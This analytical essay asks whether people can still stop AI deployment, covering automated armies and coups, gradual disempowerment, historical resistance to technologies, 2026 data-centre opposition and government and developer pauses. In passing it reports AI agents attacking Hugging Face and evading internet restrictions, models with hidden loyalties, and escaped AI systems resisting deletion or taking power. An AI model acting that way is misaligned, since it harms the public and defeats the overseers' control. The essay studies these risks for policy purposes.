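A simple example shows how much the first route would change. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers and needs at least 6,000 to hold the capital. If half refuse to fire, 5,000 remain and the ruler falls. Now suppose armed machines have replaced 8,000 of the soldiers. If half of the remaining 2,000 refuse, the ruler still has 9,000 machines and soldiers, which is enough to hold the capital.

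More generally, let *a* be the share of positions that machines fill and *r* the share of human soldiers who refuse. The refusal brings down the ruler if

(1 − *a*) × *r* > 40%

| Positions filled by machines | Share of human soldiers who must refuse |
|---|---|
| None | More than 40% |
| 25% | More than 53% |
| 50% | More than 80% |
| 80% | Impossible, even if all refuse |

In this example, soldiers lose their leverage once machines fill 60% of the positions, well before the army is fully automated. Protesters face the hardest task just before that point, because persuading 80% of an army is much harder than persuading 40%.

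The model assumes that one position can substitute for another. If the machines can't operate without 200 human technicians who arm and refuel them, those technicians could stop the whole force by staying at home. Automation would then have concentrated leverage among fewer people instead of eliminating it, though the ruler could also bribe 200 people more cheaply and watch them more easily than 10,000. Similarly, a port that has automated its cranes may be able to ignore a strike by crane drivers but still be unable to function without the people who repair the cranes.

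Another assumption in the model is that the machines always obey. Developers could train military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and if every machine ran on the same AI model, all of them might refuse together. That could be a stronger check than human conscience, because the ruler couldn't turn to more obedient troops. But a single hidden loyalty would corrupt the entire force. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to set rules against such misuse and have their systems audited for secret loyalties.

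A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a coup might not leave its human leaders in power for long. The leaders would have to trust AI systems to take control of the country, and would have few people left to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. If they did hand it over, that would be some evidence that their developers had aligned them, at least with the leaders. An AI-enabled coup could therefore end in dictatorship or AI takeover, and people who resisted it might not know which they faced.

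### Rival AI systems

Several competing AI systems would make a coup harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't corrupt every system, and that companies give several institutions access to their best models. A parliament or court with its own AI could check what the president's systems were doing. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, also favours making AI widely available. In the economist Batabyal's summary of their view in *Artificial Intelligence*, restricting AI to a few trusted holders would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

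Competition helps much less against gradual disempowerment, because it is one of the main causes. Two companies with rival AI systems may each replace their staff to keep up with the other. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Rival systems protect human influence only if some of them represent people's interests well and can keep up with the others. For this purpose, Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that would negotiate or lobby for ordinary people.

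### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects but remained under human direction. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the full effects take decades.

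*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities advanced quickly, because better AI can't by itself reform an institution. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are widely known. The guide also argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives companies, regulators and citizens many chances to shape what happens.

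Unreliable AI would also slow the replacement of people. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that usually gets the right answer but fails unpredictably needs someone to check its work, and that person keeps some leverage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's success at raising charitable donations in the 2026 experiments counts somewhat against that prediction, though the sums were tiny. They thought people could control AI systems without aligning them, and that this didn't seem particularly hard. OpenAI's trouble containing its own agents in July 2026 suggests control can be harder than they expected,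 although better routines might have prevented some of the failures.

Critics question whether a slow start is good evidence about AI's eventual effects. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier inventions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people earned their living with their brains, and that it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power as well.

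The slow diffusion of AI is a good argument against forecasts that people will lose their influence within a few years, but a weaker one against Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already gradual. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what people will do with the extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor see each decision to deploy AI as an opportunity for people to keep control, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push most of those decisions toward less human control.

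Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. Supervisors would have leverage if an AI system needed their approval before acting, because a strike would halt it, but a system that they merely watch and can interrupt would continue without them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close supervision will last, because AI systems will do too much, too quickly, for people to follow.

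### How much leverage has already gone?

Radiology is a useful early test because the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton famously predicted in 2016 that the job would disappear, and said hospitals should stop training radiologists. He has since withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. One hospital can't represent the whole economy, but it shows that an employer can adopt AI enthusiastically and still need more people. Freelance writers' earnings on one platform, by contrast, fell within months of ChatGPT's release.

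But the number of people in a job is only a rough guide to their leverage. A hospital might employ more radiologists than ever and still be able to manage without them for a month. Or it might employ very few and have to close the day they walked out, if no scan could go to a patient without a doctor's signature.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track the share of GDP that AI produces, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. Researchers could use those figures to detect a broad shift towards AI, but not to tell whether a particular group of workers or soldiers could still stop something by refusing to cooperate. To find out, an organisation would have to try running for a day without them, or researchers would have to study what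 kept working during real strikes.

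## Have workers, communities and governments been able to stop deployment?

In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas. The strike ended after three days, when their employers offered a large pay rise. The new contract rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. The employers accepted this limit even though they knew that ports in the Netherlands and China already ran terminals with very few people on the quayside.

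Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes and rejects the argument that AI will shape the future whether people like it or not, and that anyone who stands in its way is as hopeless as the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms. This is the strongest form of the forecast that AI will be deployed despite opposition. Testing it requires distinguishing between cases where opponents stop a technology in one place, delay it, change the form in which companies deploy it, or fail. The same campaign can also have different results in different countries.

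### Machines, reactors, crops and clones

| Technology | Place and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | England, 1811–16 | Opponents failed |
| Threshing machines | Southern England, 1830–31 | Delayed by years |
| Nuclear power | Italy, from 1987 | Stopped |
| Nuclear power | United States, from about 1970 | Slowed, and made much more expensive |
| Genetically modified crops | European Union, from 1998 | Nearly stopped in the fields, but not as imported animal feed |
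| Human reproductive cloning | Worldwide, from 1997 | Stopped, as far as anyone knows |

The weavers in the comparison were Luddites, who smashed knitting frames, shearing frames and looms that threatened their wages. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In Yorkshire the machines still spread quickly. E. P. Thompson reports in *The Making of the English Working Class* that the number of gig mills, which raised the surface of woollen cloth by machine, rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817. By then about a third of the county's 3,378 shearmen had no work.

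Farm labourers did better, although they were less organised. In the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830, they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines because threshing by hand was their main winter work. The government executed 19 people and shipped nearly 500 to Australia. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), found that the machines didn't return on the old scale for years. Many farmers hadn't gained much from them, because labour was cheap and farmers had to help support the labourers they put out of work through local taxes.

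Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. Voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. Neighbouring France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Opposition to a technology can therefore stop its use in one country and have little effect in another.

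Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops has limited their cultivation there but hasn't stopped imports. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules, but European farmers still grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. Yet they feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported modified soya every year. Farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares of modified crops.

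Human cloning was the easiest technology to give up. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and within a year 19 European countries had signed a treaty against cloning people. Dozens of countries have since banned it, and nobody has produced evidence of a cloned baby. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so using the method on humans would have meant many miscarriages and sick children, and hardly anyone wanted it. But one determined person can break even a widely shared norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, though most of his profession considered this unacceptable. A court later sent him to prison.

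### What the successes had in common

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because it would have harmed other people. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from nuclear power and two less familiar cases.

Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on geoengineering, including small experiments. Geoengineering includes cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for covid until ordinary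 trials had led to several approvals.

In all three cases, people came to see the technology, or breaking the rules about it, as disgraceful. A company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked a fine and, worse, doctors and regulators refusing to deal with it again. The norm was strongest where regulators could enforce it. Regulators also had a personal reason to be strict, since the public blames them when something they approve goes wrong but gives them little credit when it goes well.

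Early restrictions also tended to strengthen the case against a technology. Nuclear plants got cheaper with every doubling of total capacity until about 1970, when regulation and protest began to slow construction. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, costs stopped falling, and high costs became another argument against building. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. Opponents of geoengineering similarly object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but this is partly because they have blocked experiments.

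AI Impacts is unsure how much of this applies to AI. The taboo on geoengineering took hold before many people had built careers in the field, whereas many people already have careers in AI. Even at that early stage, the geoengineering taboo depended on a small group. When the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is being built, but they might not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI system or updating a search engine.

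Partly stopping deployment may also reduce risk less for AI than for nuclear power. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, stopping nine developers out of ten might achieve very little.

The temptation to deploy AI is also greater than in AI Impacts' cases. AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone in those cases was really tempted, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public. Pfizer, for example, wouldn't have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. AI companies expect to keep a large share of what their systems earn. When AI Impacts wrote, it put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. By 2026 the largest American technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion in a year on data centres and AI, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion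 in 2026* (2026).

AI Impacts searched for examples of restraint, so these cases don't show how often resistance works, but they do show that people sometimes turn down a valuable technology. The Luddites' defeat fits the same pattern, because their employers kept the profits, competed with each other and had the law on their side.

### Counting cancelled data centres

The AI industry is vulnerable to local opposition because it needs enormous buildings, and a developer has to get permission for each one from people who will live beside it. In 2026 many of them refused. In February, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, unanimously rejected a small data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), more than 300 people came to the meeting, in a room built for 80, and more than 300 American cities, towns and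 counties have imposed bans or temporary halts on data centres.

Several organisations have tried to measure the effect of local opposition. Data Center Watch, a research project, counts both blocked and delayed projects. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years. Its *Q1 2026* report found twice as much in three months, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the following quarter. Heatmap, a news company that also sells data on such disputes, counts only projects cancelled after sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a third set of figures, from Relae.

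| Source of the count | Period | Outcome counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to early 2025 | Blocked | $18 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Two years to early 2025 | Delayed | $46 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
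| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 projects, $64 billion |

The totals differ. Heatmap's total includes about $130 billion for July through September, twice Relae's figure for the same months. Only about 60% of projects disclose their expected cost, so a few very large ones can change the result. But all three sources report a sharp increase. Relae counted more than twice as many cancellations as in the same quarter of 2025, and Heatmap's third-quarter total was larger than its total for all of 2025.

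Of Relae's 16 cancellations, local governments formally refused seven projects and blocked four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. That is a better record than most of the rebels and protesters in earlier centuries had.

Dividing the $260 billion by the $800 billion does not give the share of the industry that opponents have stopped, because the first figure covers planned spending that might have taken years and the second covers a single year. A developer that loses in one town can also apply in the next. Some of the cancelled projects might never have gone ahead anyway, because developers propose far more than they build. Requests to connect large users to the Texas grid add up to 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. The head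 of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

Even so, opponents have stopped projects by some of the richest companies in the world. In October 2026, Amazon dropped a plan for four data centre buildings on a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, which it had bought for $427 million. According to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, Amazon promised in a settlement never to build data centres there and will use most of the land for housing and other development. But the agreement didn't close any of Loudoun's roughly 233 existing data centre buildings, which provide about 39% of the county's budget.

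Opposition has also spread beyond the United States. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports a freeze on planning permission for new large data centres in Scotland and a Danish law that could put them last in the queue for electricity. The South Korean government has made AI data centres a national priority, but residents of one district in Seoul had protested for 172 days by mid-August. Officials there now require consent from most people living within 200 metres of a proposed site.

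### What the voters asked for

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), exaggerates, because most of the measures weren't bans. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that several apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical power, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days.

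Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, including Granville and Piqua, and four that banned only data centres above 25 megawatts. One of the strictest measures passed in Kansas, where voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and required another public vote to lift it.

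When a vote goes against data centres, state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review adds that the vote may make these projects more valuable, since fewer competitors can build nearby and owners may be able to charge higher rents.

Voters were also mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, rather than AI itself. A developer can meet many of those objections by paying for its own power supply or moving to an emptier county, without changing what the AI systems in the building do. In July, a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. If it became law, it would change who pays for AI and perhaps how quickly companies can expand, but not what they may deploy.

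### A pause in Texas

Texas is the clearest test of whether a government can enforce a halt it orders. In early August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its review of new connections (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Some people doubted from the start that this would do much. Policy watchers noted that Abbott had given few details and that the industry readily supported the plan (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*).

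On September 21, Abbott went further and told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished. Texas Public Radio reported in *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026) that Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had found at least 16 permits issued by the agency after the order. The agency and the governor's office denied this. Two days after its first denial, the agency announced that it had suspended permits and shut down its automated application system. Applicants then had to physically deliver their papers so that staff could check whether a data centre was involved.

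The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, after hearing that ERCOT had collected the information it needed, although ERCOT didn't plan to deliver its reports until December 10. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January, lasting until lawmakers can write stricter rules.

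So far, the Texas pause amounts to a delay of about three months for new grid connections and less than two months for environmental permits, with exceptions. Opponents may have gained more than that suggests. The governor had welcomed the industry and accepted $9 million from donors connected with it, but he felt he had to halt it during his campaign. He then lost to a candidate who promised to halt it for longer, though many other issues could have decided the election.

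Before Texas acted, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order in July that paused state permits for any data centre drawing 50 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature came within one vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year.

### Contracts and laws about how AI is used

Workers have mostly bargained over how employers may use AI and have rarely demanded a ban. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Their contract lets a writer use AI with the studio's agreement, but bars studios from requiring it or from treating AI-generated text as a writer's work to pay the writer less. Actors also struck that year and won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent and pay before making a digital copy of that actor. Studios could still use AI for many other purposes.

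These unions had unusual advantages. Writers' and actors' unions cover nearly all of the studios' regular workforce, and a film can't be made with only part of its cast. Dockworkers control ports that a large share of the country's trade has to pass through. In contrast, the freelance writers and translators who lost income after ChatGPT appeared had no common employer and no contract to renegotiate. The unions' successes are therefore evidence only about workers who still have leverage, and it is unclear whether those workers will have as much when their contracts expire.

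State laws have also changed how AI is deployed without stopping it. California bars employers from firing someone on the decision of an AI system alone, but software can still recommend whom to fire if a person makes the decision. How much this protects workers depends on whether that person considers each case or just approves a list. Illinois has passed an AI audit law, but an audit can end with permission to continue. People who want AI kept out of decisions like firing altogether would count these laws as defeats.

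### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic in a letter to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company's statement, quoted by Willison, says the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that, to comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

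The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and that customers began to regain access on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what technical or policy changes Anthropic had made. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

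In the terms used for the older technologies, the order delayed the two models by 18 days and changed the conditions under which Anthropic offered them. It also showed that a government can get a leading AI model switched off within hours, at least when the company is based in that country, runs the model on machines it controls and chooses to obey. The same order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

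The order came two days after the Forecasting Research Institute closed a survey that asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. The June order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

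Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the enforcement powers that the EU's AI Act would provide from August 2026 and to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought companies would hold back voluntarily, so governments wouldn't need to act. They also thought governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may release it. The events of June partly support both groups. The government acted suddenly against a leading model, but only after its release, and with GPT-5.6 it made a request that the company accepted.

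A 50% chance of one restriction is also a much weaker forecast than a 50% chance that governments will be able to stop dangerous systems. Even an order that lasted only a week would presumably count as a restriction.

### A president who won't slow down

None of this has persuaded President Donald Trump to slow AI, and in late September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" it. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports his warning that communities which reject data centres will become "backwards and poor". He has also urged developers to pay local people a "dividend" in return for their support, effectively admitting that local refusal matters.

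The industry is still growing fast. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, but it expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to be ready on time (Dagens PS, *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*). Local opposition delays some projects, as do shortages of power and equipment.

Growth from 31 to 66 gigawatts adds 35 gigawatts in two years. If opponents stopped a third of that and nobody built the lost capacity elsewhere, companies would add only about 23 gigawatts in two years, and at that pace they would need three years to add all 35. By this rough estimate, a very successful campaign would delay the growth by about one year. The delay would be shorter if companies moved their projects abroad or got more work out of each chip.

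The value of a year's delay depends on how people use it. People who think AI will soon be an ordinary technology would view the delay as expensive, but those who expect dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them would see it as time for safety research and for drawing up the emergency plans that officials in RAND's exercise found missing.

### When the companies stopped themselves

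Developers themselves imposed some of the largest halts of 2026. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent again got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and most tool use by its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its instructions in internal tests.

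These decisions differ from the victories of town councils because OpenAI chose when to stop, decided what would count as safe enough to continue, and could restart without anyone's permission. Shelving one model evidently did not keep OpenAI from developing a stronger one. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which was faster at hacking than GPT-6 Astra.

The pauses count against the simplest version of the inevitability argument, in which competition prevents a leading company from stopping for even a few weeks. OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals were still selling their models. But it acted after a public embarrassment, when politicians and regulators were already asking questions, and fear of what they might do next may have mattered as much as caution. It is hard to know how a company would respond to a similar problem that nobody outside had noticed.

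Employees have pressed for restraint too, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Companies don't have to comply, but the signatories may have more leverage than most protesters because developers depend on a fairly small number of researchers who could easily find other work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that this leverage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

### What a zoning fight has to do with a hostile AI

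Opponents won these disputes because the companies needed something from them. A developer needs a permit, a grid connection and a loan. It publishes its plans, attends the hearing and obeys the court if it loses. It also wants to make money, so opponents can win by making a project more expensive than the alternatives. Amazon gave up its Loudoun site partly to avoid a costly lawsuit.

A hostile AI system that had escaped its developer's control would have no reason to apply for permission, couldn't lose an election, and wouldn't stop because a town had voted against it. If it was fighting to avoid deletion, fines and delays wouldn't persuade it to give up. New Brunswick's victory is therefore very weak evidence about whether people would win an open conflict, and someone can consistently believe both that citizens can stop data centres and that a superintelligence would defeat humanity.

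The disputes matter more for the earlier steps in the chain. A system that nobody builds or deploys can't attack anyone, and governments have now interrupted deployment at short notice several times. Limits on data centres also restrict how many copies of a system could run, including escaped copies. But they will do little to reduce the risk if they only move the same machines to places with weaker supervision.

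Private power plants could make data centres harder to switch off. Kern reports that a Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new users of the grid to accept disconnection in an emergency. He also finds that the projects getting built in Texas tend to have their own power supply, and mentions a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no connection to the grid. Private plants address the complaint that data centres drive up household bills, but they also prevent the grid operator from cutting the power. Officials who needed a data centre shut down would have to rely on its owner or send someone to the site.

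The Texas permits are more directly relevant to planning an emergency shutdown. The governor gave a clear order and the agency accepted it, but an automated system went on issuing permits for weeks while officials told reporters that it wasn't. An outside group pointed this out at a public meeting on October 7, about two weeks before the agency acted. Nobody was facing an intelligent opponent, and the few extra permits did little harm. In an emergency, the same delay between giving an order and carrying it out could give a hostile system weeks to spread.
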